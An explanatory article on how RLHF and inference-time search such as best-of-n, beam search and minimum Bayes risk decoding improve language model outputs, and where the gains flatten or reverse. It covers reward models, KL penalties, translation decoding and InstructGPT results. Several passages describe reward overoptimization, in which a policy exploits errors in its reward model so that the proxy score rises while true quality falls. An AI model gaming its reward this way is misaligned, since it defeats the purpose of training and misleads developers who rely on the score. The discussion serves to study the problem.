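# How much RLHF and inference-time search improve language model outputs, and where the gains stop

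## Two ways to improve a trained model's answers, and how improvement is measured

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. It learns that distribution in pretraining, by predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Continuing a web page is a different task from following an instruction, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gave that mismatch as the reason making models bigger does not by itself make them more helpful.

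Developers improve a trained model's answers in two main ways. The first is to change the model's weights so that good answers become more probable, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The second, called inference-time search, leaves the weights alone and uses more computation when the model answers, for instance by drawing many answers and keeping the best one. Both need a way to tell better answers from worse ones, and for open-ended requests that is usually a model of human preference.

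### The RLHF pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues used three training steps to turn GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, into an instruction-following model called InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, still presents the same three steps as the standard method.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the pretrained model learns to imitate those answers. This teaches the model the basic behaviour of an assistant, but good examples are expensive to collect. For qualities such as tone or harmlessness, there is often no single right answer, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

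So the next step collects comparisons. OpenAI's labellers saw between four and nine answers to the same prompt and ranked them, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. The pairs train a reward model: a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, r. Training rests on an assumption known as the Bradley-Terry model, that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

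P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. For each pair, with r_w the score of the preferred answer and r_l the score of the other, training minimizes

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

The loss is log 2, or 0.69, when the two answers have equal scores. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when the other answer leads by two, so pairs that the reward model currently orders wrongly have the most influence on training. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the loss, and a reward of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

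The labels are noisy, with OpenAI's training labellers agreeing with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward model therefore learns something like the labellers' average preference, and labellers sometimes choose the answer that is worse by that standard.

In the last step the fine-tuned model becomes the policy, the model under training, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn higher scores. The policy answers a prompt and the reward model scores the answer. An algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and the tokens of worse ones less so. PPO limits how much the policy can change in any one update. A separate brake acts over the whole run, because training maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model:

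average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_SFT)

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy and β the weight of the penalty. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)] over the policy's answers. It is zero when the policy and the SFT model are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the SFT model seldom gave. Developers add the penalty because a policy that drifts far enough from the SFT model can exploit errors in the reward model.

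The importance of the penalty varies a good deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic set β to 0.001. The KL divergence typically stayed under 100 nats, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a reward point, and they thought it might be unnecessary.

Developers have since changed parts of RLHF. Direct preference optimization trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards scores answers with a check, such as a test suite for code, instead of predicted preference.

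### Best-of-n: the same scorer at answering time

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. The model generates n independent answers to a prompt, a scorer rates them all, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

The scorer can be the same reward model that RLHF trains against. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues used one reward model both ways, with a GPT-3 model that answered questions using a web browser. They ran PPO against the reward model, and they also sampled 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one it scored highest. Reinforcement learning requires one training run, after which each answer takes no more compute than before. Best-of-64 needs no training beyond the reward model, but every answer requires 64 generations and 64 scorings.

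(Many papers call best-of-n "rejection sampling". The term is ambiguous: in a textbook chapter published by Manning it means fine-tuning the model on its own best-scored answers, which moves the cost back to training time.)

The two methods are closer than they look. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write as

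π*(y|x) ∝ π_SFT(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. One extra reward point multiplies an answer's probability relative to other answers by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Jiao, Chen and Li (2025), in *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance*, studied a softened best-of-n that draws n answers and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), instead of always taking the top answer. They proved that as n grows, the resulting distribution converges to the RLHF optimum for the same β. The proof assumes bounded rewards and concerns the ideal optimum, which a real PPO run only approximates. Still, it means that RLHF and best-of-n both shift the same starting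 distribution toward answers that the same scorer rates highly. In this idealized picture, neither can produce an answer to which the starting model gives no probability, so both depend on coverage, which is how much probability the starting model gives to high-quality answers.

### Win rates, log-odds, accuracy and KL

Most results on open-ended answers are reported as a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Ties usually count as half a win. The Bradley-Terry formula converts a win rate w into a difference in reward equal to its log-odds, log[w / (1 − w)]. One reward point corresponds to a win rate of about 73%, two points to 88% and three to 95%. The conversion is exact for a single pair of answers and approximate for two models whose answers vary. Elo ratings measure the same difference in other units, with one reward point equal to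 about 174 Elo points.

A win rate is meaningful only relative to a particular opponent. Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. InstructGPT was the same model in both comparisons, so the 0.8 drop in its log-odds lead, from 1.7 to 0.9, is roughly how much the better prompt helped GPT-3.

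A win rate also cannot exceed 100%, so equal gains in reward raise it less as it nears that limit. A gain of one reward point raises a win rate from 50% to 73%, but a gain of nearly one point raises it only from 95% to 98%. If each model in a series improves on the last by the same amount in log-odds, a graph of their win rates against a fixed old opponent will eventually flatten, as if progress were running out.

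Benchmark accuracy is the share of a fixed set of questions that a model answers correctly. Measuring it requires questions with right answers but no comparison with another model, and it cannot exceed 100%. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Accuracy and preference can move in opposite directions. The Anthropic researchers found that RLHF tended to raise benchmark scores for their large models and lower them for their small ones, even though crowdworkers preferred the conversation of both after RLHF.

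The other axis of many graphs in this field is KL divergence, which measures how far optimization has moved the answers from where they started. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives a simple case. If a procedure keeps drawing answers until one falls inside a chosen set, the KL divergence is minus the log of the probability of that set. For the top tenth of answers, that is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

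### What best-of-n gives with a perfect scorer

Suppose that the scorer always picks the truly best answer and that no two answers tie. How often does the winner of n draws beat one fresh draw from the same model? Put all n + 1 answers in one pile. Each is equally likely to be the best of the pile, so the fresh one comes out on top with probability 1/(n + 1), and best-of-n wins the rest of the time:

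win rate = n / (n + 1)

Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound in general; ties can only lower it.

The table gives the result for a single draw and for n = 4, 16 and 64, with three companion figures explained below it.

| Answers drawn (n) | Win rate, perfect judge | Win rate, noisy judge | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | KL divergence, in nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
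| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 69% | 1.03 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 81% | 1.77 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 87% | 2.34 | 3.17 |

Each row draws four times as many answers as the one above. The first quadrupling adds 30 points to the win rate, the next adds 14 and the last adds about 4. Drawing one more answer after the first n raises the win rate by 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)], which is about 17 points for the second answer and 0.02 points for the sixty-fifth. The calculation assumes a scorer that makes no mistakes, so the falling returns come from sampling alone.

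The win-rate scale causes part of the flattening. The odds in favour of best-of-n are n to 1, so its log-odds are log n, which rises by the same 1.39 each time n quadruples. But returns also fall when quality is measured directly. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, the expected best of n draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean at n = 4 and 1.77 at n = 16, according to a table from the University of Washington. An approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives 2.34 at n = 64.

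For large n, the figure grows roughly as the square root of 2 log n. This formula approximates the shape of the curve but is a poor guide to its height. *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014) gives the true value for 50 draws as 2.25, while the formula gives 2.80. For a million draws, the true value is only 4.86. Going from 64 answers to a million, a factor of more than 15,000, therefore raises the figure about as much as going from one answer to somewhat more than 64.

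The column for a noisy judge also requires assuming that one standard deviation of quality is worth one reward point. Human raters who choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts would then favour the perfectly chosen answer only 69%, 81% and 87% of the time. A measured win rate below n/(n + 1) therefore doesn't prove that the scorer chose badly, because the raters may have disagreed.

The last column comes from the standard formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n:

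KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For years papers treated this formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is an upper bound, close to the exact value when the model is unlikely to give the same answer twice in n draws. The bound grows with the logarithm of n, so best-of-n can apply only a small amount of optimization unless n is very large. OpenAI reported that its reinforcement learning runs, on tasks such as summarization, typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need n near 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

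Two methods can move a model the same KL distance from its starting point but improve its answers by different amounts. If answer quality is normally distributed, no policy can gain more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. The RLHF optimum, which is an exponential tilt of the original distribution, reaches this maximum. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL distance of 1.84 nats, at which the maximum gain is 1.92 standard deviations. It gains 1.77, or 92% of the maximum. A real reinforcement learning run usually does worse than the ideal at small distances.

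The square root also implies that the ideal form of RLHF has diminishing returns, because doubling the gain takes four times the KL divergence. In practice, the Anthropic researchers found that reward rose roughly in line with the square root of KL during training.

### Three meanings of "limit"

When people write that RLHF or search has reached a limit, they may mean that gains are slowing, that gains have stopped, or that further training or search makes the answers worse. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support another.

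Gains normally slow, as the arithmetic of best-of-n shows. Where to stop then depends on the price of computation, and cheaper computation justifies going further. Gains from RLHF also slow because good answers are harder to rank than mediocre ones. In the Anthropic experiments, the reward model's accuracy fell from 74% on pairs of answers from the earliest model to 67% on pairs from models that RLHF had already improved.

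On a plateau, more of the same effort brings no further improvement. In a minimal example from Beirami and colleagues, a model has only two possible answers, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. With enough draws, best-of-n almost always returns the good one. A single fresh draw is also good half the time, and those ties count as half a win, so the win rate levels off at 75%. The true KL divergence stops at log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the standard formula keeps rising with n. The scorer is perfect here too, so the plateau arises because the model has no better answers, and only a different model could produce better ones.

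Optimization can make answers worse only if the scorer is imperfect. Optimizing too far against a proxy reward, a score that stands in for true quality, can lower that quality. This is called overoptimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) set out to measure it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The proxy reward may keep rising while quality falls, so a developer can detect the decline only with a separate measure of quality, such as new human comparisons.

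## Searching for the most probable text makes it worse

Best-of-n needs a scorer, and the simplest one is the language model itself, which already gives a probability to every text it could write. For years, machine translation developers searched for the translation with the highest probability. Their results are the earliest clear case of a search limit, since a little search improved the translations but more search made them worse. When two researchers used a search guaranteed to find the most probable translation, more than half of the translations came out blank.

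### Greedy, beam and exact search

The probability a model assigns to a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A special token ends the text. The most probable text is called the mode, and there are too many candidates to find it by listing them all. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) point out in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* that with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible translations of 20 tokens or fewer than atoms in the observable universe.

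Suppose a model has to translate the German phrase "starker Schneefall" (heavy snow), and every translation has either two words or none. The probabilities here are invented.

| First token | Its probability | Likeliest second word | Its probability | Whole translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong | 0.50 | snowfall | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Heavy | 0.35 | snow | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| (end of text) | 0.15 | none | – | 0.15 |

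Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Here it picks "Strong" and then "snowfall", which gives a translation with probability 0.12. Beam search keeps the k most probable partial texts at each step, extends each with every possible token, and keeps the k most probable results. With a beam width of k = 2, it keeps "Heavy" after the first step and so finds "Heavy snow", which is more probable than "Strong snowfall" and also better English. With k = 3, it also keeps the blank translation and returns it, because it is more probable than "Heavy snow".

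Exact search is guaranteed to return the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne made it feasible by using the fact that adding a token can never raise a text's probability. The search can therefore abandon a partial text as soon as its probability drops below that of the best complete text so far. In the example, the search starts with beam search's 0.14 as the probability to beat. It tries the end-of-text token first, which gives a blank text with probability 0.15, the new best. Every continuation of "Strong" and "Heavy" falls below 0.15, which proves that the blank text is the mode.

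### The beam search curse

In the statistical translation systems that preceded neural ones, a wider beam usually gave better translations, with diminishing returns. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) tested whether the same was true of neural systems, using the University of Edinburgh's systems for eight language pairs. It measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how much a translation's wording overlaps with a human reference.

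In almost every case, translation quality peaked and then fell as the beam widened, mainly because wider beams returned shorter translations. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech to English to about 30 for English to Romanian. Dividing each translation's score by its length raised peak quality for five of the eight language pairs and usually moved the peak to widths of 30 to 50, but quality still dropped beyond that. Yang, Huang and Ma's *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) gave the pattern its name.

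*Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation* (Ott et al., 2018) found that wider beams also made English-to-French models more likely to copy the English sentence instead of translating it. The share of copies rose from 2.6% at width 1 to 3.5% at width 20. A copy begins with a word that is improbable in French, so a narrow beam discards it immediately. A wide beam keeps it, and because the rest of the copy is easy to predict, its total probability catches up with that of the other candidates.

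These results left open whether beam search was a poor search method or the most probable text was a poor target. Stahlberg and Byrne settled the question for one English-to-German model by running exact search on 2,169 news sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Sentences where search missed the mode | Blank translations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
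| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

Beam search did well because it often failed to find the mode, the model's most probable output. Even a width of 100, ten times slower than a width of 10, missed the mode for 53.6% of sentences. For the main model, the mode was blank for almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens. A larger, highly tuned model had fewer blank modes, 25.8% of all sentences, so better modelling reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

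Forbidding empty translations did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 0.3 to 0.5 times its length. When they instead constrained exact search to the length of the human reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU on about half of the test set, against 37.0 for beam search. Most of the damage in this model therefore came from translations being the wrong length, though in real use the right length is not known in advance.

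### Why the most probable text is untypical

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 sets of 100 flips. Exactly ten tails come up in 13% of sets, because there are 17 trillion such sequences. The most probable sequence is therefore a bad description of what the coin normally does. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) extends this point to language models, as distributions over a very large number of possible texts.

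Like the sequences with ten tails, good translations share their probability among many wordings, while there is only one blank translation. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, drew 1,000 random translations of each test sentence from models covering six translation directions. Depending on the direction, 3% to 33% of sentences got at least one blank translation, and those sentences averaged only 1.2 blanks per 1,000 draws. Between English and German, all the distinct translations in 1,000 draws together accounted for just 7% to 9% of the total probability. When probability is spread that thinly, a text with a probability of one in a thousand can easily be the most probable one.

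*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can have a blank mode, so a blank mode need not mean that the model has learned translation badly. Suppose that a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and that a fraction ε of the training examples are instead drawn evenly from ten bad texts. Each good abstract has probability (1 − ε)/2^100 and each bad text has probability ε/10. A bad text is then the mode whenever ε exceeds about 8 × 10^(−30), which no real dataset could avoid. The threshold is higher when there are fewer good answers, and is one third for a short sentence with 20 good translations and ten bad ones.

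### The likelihood trap

Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appears among texts of equal length. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues had the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, continue news articles and other web text for exactly 30 tokens. They picked 100 continuations spread across the range of probabilities, and crowdworkers from a pool of 146 rated each on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

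Ratings rose with probability up to a log-probability of −58.09, an average probability of about 14% per token, then fell. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons football team, a reasonable continuation had a log-probability of −74. Another continuation, at −14, was about 10^26 times as probable but soon began repeating the prompt word for word. At the low end, a continuation of a different prompt had a log-probability of −229 and was gibberish.

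Zhang and colleagues called this the likelihood trap. Fewer than 0.5% of ordinary samples were more probable than the turning point, so ordinary sampling almost never reaches the trap, but a search for high-probability text leads directly to it. The location of the turning point depends on the model and the length of the text, and this estimate is rough because it is based on only 100 sentences.

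They also used the finding to design "selective sampling", which favoured probable texts but rejected any more probable than the turning point. Raters liked its output least of all the methods compared. One likely reason is that the right cut-off differs from prompt to prompt. Probability helps screen out gibberish but is a weak guide to which of several sensible texts is best.

### Cleaning up the mode, or choosing by consensus

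Yoshida and colleagues argue that search can find good modes, or most probable outputs, if it excludes the degenerate ones. For a Chinese sentence about a bombing in Thailand, their translation model's mode was blank, with a log-probability of −7.91. When they restricted exact search to 12-token outputs, it returned "The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people", at −9.60. Almost all modes found this way were fluent when the required length was long enough, but exact search took too much computation beyond 12 tokens.

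LLaMA-7B, a Meta model from 2023, had additional bad modes, such as repetitions of the prompt, so the researchers added a classifier to beam search to steer it away from poor outputs. Human raters preferred the result 55% of the time and ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time, with the rest ties. However, the classifier was trained on a reward model's scores, so it may have selected for general quality as well as removing degenerate text, and the experiment is weak evidence about probability alone.

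Minimum Bayes risk decoding gives up on the mode altogether. It draws S candidates, y_1 to y_S, and returns the one that is most similar to the others on average:

chosen answer = the candidate h that maximizes (1/S) · Σ u(y_s, h)

Here u measures similarity, usually with a metric for comparing a translation with a reference. An empty output is unlike the other candidates, so it isn't chosen even if it is the most probable text. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the rule becomes majority voting. With 30 candidates, Eikema and Aziz got about the same average quality as beam search on their test sets. The method did better for translation into Nepali and Sinhala, where training data was scarce, and worse between English and German.

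The choice of utility function u mattered a great deal. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) chose from 1,000 candidate translations and had professional translators mark the errors. For English to German, beam search had an error score of 2.03. Choosing with BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, cut it to 1.57, but choosing with another neural metric, YiSi, raised it to 2.45. Human translations scored 0.39. Among the beam search, BLEURT and human translations, those with fewer errors were less probable under the model, with average log-probabilities of −11.5, −18.7 and −38.0 respectively.

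Even a better metric can mislead when it is used to choose the output. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found that a metric overrates the translations it helped choose, compared with human ratings. Other neural metrics also overrated them, so evaluating with a different one was not enough. Choosing with several metrics at once reduced the problem, and human raters preferred the results.

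### Do instruction-tuned models still show the effect?

A language model's most probable output can be blank, though this was less common in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on 1,000 prompts and found that the most probable output was blank for 70.7% of them with the original LLaMA-7B, compared with 16% and 7.7% for two fine-tuned versions, Alpaca and Guanaco. The blanks from the fine-tuned versions mostly came from open-ended requests. These are small models from 2023, so the percentages should not be applied to the models of late 2026.

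Production translation systems still mostly use beam widths of 4 to 10, according to *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026). *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025) found that large language models translated better with a beam of width 5 than with sampling. For general-purpose assistants, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (2025) reports that adding beams does not always improve the output of preference-trained models.

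RLHF gives a reason to expect high-quality answers to have low probability under the SFT model, the model before RLHF. In the ideal solution given earlier, an answer's log-probability after RLHF equals its log-probability under the SFT model plus r/β, minus a constant. The answers a tuned model typically gives have similar log-probabilities after tuning, so among them, a higher reward must go with a lower probability under the SFT model. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) derives this trade-off and confirms it in experiments.

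Reasoning problems are the main counterexample. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du sampled from a model's distribution raised to a power α greater than 1. With α = 4, a text twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable. The method used no reward or further training, yet it matched a model trained with reinforcement learning. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical versions of the method never reach the intended distribution. They reproduced most of the gain with a simple search that periodically keeps the most probable partial answers. When they trained a model to match the intended distribution closely, the improvements were noisy and appeared only for some models and tasks.

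So selecting for probability can help with mathematics. This is less surprising than it seems, because all of these methods stop far short of finding the most probable text, and beam search with a narrow beam helped translation too.

In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) tested beam search on 5,975 reasoning questions with three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The search scored whole reasoning steps by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is per token. Increasing the beam width from 1 to 4 left one model's accuracy unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. The larger drop is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it may be chance.

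Dalal and colleagues attribute the losses to noise in the score. If one candidate among n is right and leads the others by Δ in true quality, and the scorer's errors have standard deviation σ, then the luckiest wrong candidate catches up once n passes roughly

1 + e^(Δ²/(2σ²))

That number is fewer than three candidates when Δ equals σ, and about 91 when Δ is three times σ. This explains why a noisy score soon stops being reliable, but not why accuracy would fall below that of a single random draw. With independent errors of equal size, the right candidate always has a better chance of the top score than any one of the wrong ones, so choosing by score still beats choosing at random. Accuracy can fall below that of a random draw only if the score is systematically higher for worse reasoning, as GPT-2's probabilities were for repetitive text.

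Search produces more of whatever its score rewards. Dalal and colleagues kept the models and the search the same but replaced perplexity with a reward model trained to judge reasoning steps. With that score, a search width of 4 raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points.

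## InstructGPT: the size of the first large gain from human feedback

Dalal and colleagues' search needed a reward model to supply a useful score. Years earlier, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT against such a score. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues found that labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (1.3B) to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. This comparison is a good place to look for the most that RLHF can add, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas later preference training usually starts from a model that already follows them.

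### The precursor: summarizing Reddit posts

OpenAI first got a large gain from human feedback on a narrower task, summarization. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens, using about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries. Labellers compared each model's summary with the one that the post's author had written. They preferred the summary from the 1.3B model trained with human feedback 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the human-written summaries, the figure was 43%. The gap is 0.73 in log-odds, which corresponds to a win rate of about 67% if the two models had been compared directly.

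The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained about a third of their advantage over supervised models at 6.7B parameters. With length held equal, labellers still preferred the 6.7B feedback model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries about 65% of the time.

The models trained on human feedback also received more labour and compute than the supervised models. Collecting comparisons between summaries took thousands of labeller hours, and reinforcement learning for the 6.7B model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues could not put the same effort into collecting high-quality example summaries, so their supervised models imitated summaries written by Reddit users. Better examples might have narrowed the gap.

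### How OpenAI trained and tested InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method to almost anything OpenAI's customers asked for. Most prompts came from people trying earlier versions of the model in the Playground, OpenAI's web interface. Nearly half were requests for a piece of writing, and over 96% were in English.

About 40 contractors supplied the human data. Ouyang and colleagues used 13,000 prompts with written demonstrations for SFT, 33,000 prompts with ranked answers for the reward model, and 31,000 unlabeled prompts for reinforcement learning. They trained policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B parameters, each using the same 6B reward model, because training a 175B reward model could be unstable.

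The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training. The 175B InstructGPT won 85% of comparisons against GPT-3 (±3 points) and 71% against GPT-3 given worked examples (±4 points). On tasks where the answer must use only information in the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT invented content 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

Two checks support the result. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of particular labellers. The results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse on these. The second check was needed because customers had written the original test prompts for instruction-following models, which could have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage.

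InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage used about 1.6% as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the 175B SFT model and 60 for the 175B InstructGPT, compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10^15 operations per second.)

### Prompting, SFT and reinforcement learning

GPT-3 was a weak baseline. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the post announcing the InstructGPT models, gives an example in which GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 replied with a list of similar requests, about gravity, relativity and the big bang, which was a plausible continuation of a web page but useless as an answer.

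A better prompt fixed much of this. Two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for text to add before the customer's request, and they kept the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. With that prompt, GPT-3 closed almost half of the headline gap with InstructGPT.

Dividing the rest between SFT and reinforcement learning is harder. The table compares the 175B InstructGPT with four models of the same size. For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a public collection of academic language tasks phrased as instructions.

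| Opponent | InstructGPT's win rate | Lead in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 85% | 1.73 |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% | 1.27 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% | 0.90 |
| SFT model | 73.4% | 1.02 |

Labellers ranked the SFT model above the prompted GPT-3, although the last two rows seem to imply that SFT added nothing to a good prompt. Leads in log-odds do not add up exactly here. The FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons with the SFT model, a log-odds deficit of 0.86. Adding InstructGPT's lead of 1.02 over the SFT model predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78%. This is possibly because labellers see little difference between any of the models on some prompts, or disagree with each other, which limits the win rate of even a much better model.

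We can still split the gain roughly. Labellers rated the FLAN model about as highly as the prompted GPT-3, so the step from a good prompt to SFT was probably about as large as the step from SFT to reinforcement learning. Together those two steps added 0.90 in the direct comparison. On that basis, prompting accounts for about half of the 1.73, and SFT and reinforcement learning for about a quarter each. If we take the 1.02 at face value instead, reinforcement learning accounts for nearly three fifths.

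Even the part of the gain attributed to reinforcement learning includes the effect of extra human data. The SFT model learned only from demonstrations, while InstructGPT also benefited from rankings on 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues did not test how much the same labelling effort would have helped if put into more demonstrations.

The steps also improved different things. OpenAI published these averages across the three model sizes:

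| Measure | GPT-3 | After SFT | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with invented content | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Answers appropriate for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

SFT alone produced the least invented content, and reinforcement learning reversed part of that improvement. (The post's figure for InstructGPT, 17%, is slightly below the paper's 21%.) On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the whole gain came after SFT. The instructions to labellers may explain the rise in invented content. During training, labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness, and OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness first only in the final evaluation.

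### Was RLHF worth a hundredfold increase in size?

The 1.3B InstructGPT beat a model more than 100 times its size, even when that model had worked examples in its prompt. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in size, "at least for our customers' natural language task distribution".

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to measure such gains by how much more training compute would produce the same improvement. From published results, they estimated that InstructGPT's training was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900-fold for instruction following and more than 130-fold on some other benchmarks, but gave no gain on many benchmarks. They caution that their individual estimates are uncertain.

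The InstructGPT paper's benchmark results show the same divide. Scores in the next table are out of 100, and every model had worked examples in its prompt. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a text, and DROP also requires steps such as counting or subtraction.

| Benchmark | GPT-3, 1.3B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | SFT, 175B | RLHF without pretraining text, 175B | InstructGPT, 175B |
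| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HellaSwag | 55.0 | 55.9 | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuADv2 | 58.9 | 58.3 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 25.4 | 23.9 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 31.4 | 27.7 | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

On all four, the 1.3B InstructGPT scored about the same as the 1.3B GPT-3 or worse, and far below the 175B GPT-3. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) gives a more extreme example, the task of removing offensive words from a sentence, where success depended almost entirely on model size rather than human feedback. The 1.3B InstructGPT succeeded 2.5% of the time, the 175B GPT-3 38.5% and the 175B InstructGPT 35.6%.

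The 1.3B model takes little compute to run, but it was trained with a 6B-parameter reward model, so its training relied on a larger model's ability to distinguish good answers from bad.

Later OpenAI models fit the pattern. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4 before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The average score rose from 73.7% to 74.0%, but scores on individual exams changed much more, in both directions. A chemistry olympiad score rose from 51.7% to 63.3%, while SAT mathematics fell from 91.4% to 86.2%. *GPT-Fathom* (2023) found that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained with SFT and then PPO, matched its base model or did slightly worse on most benchmarks, except in coding.

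OpenAI said the training unlocked abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting. It argued that fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. The benchmark results support this for the models of 2022 and 2023. They also explain how a small model could beat a large one. Most customers wanted usable writing, and GPT-3 often did not attempt the task.

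### Benchmark regressions and the pretraining mix

Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts alone made the 175B model worse at several other tasks. It scored 18 points below GPT-3 on SQuADv2 and 13 points below on translation. Ouyang and colleagues called such losses an "alignment tax" because they give developers a reason to prefer the untuned model.

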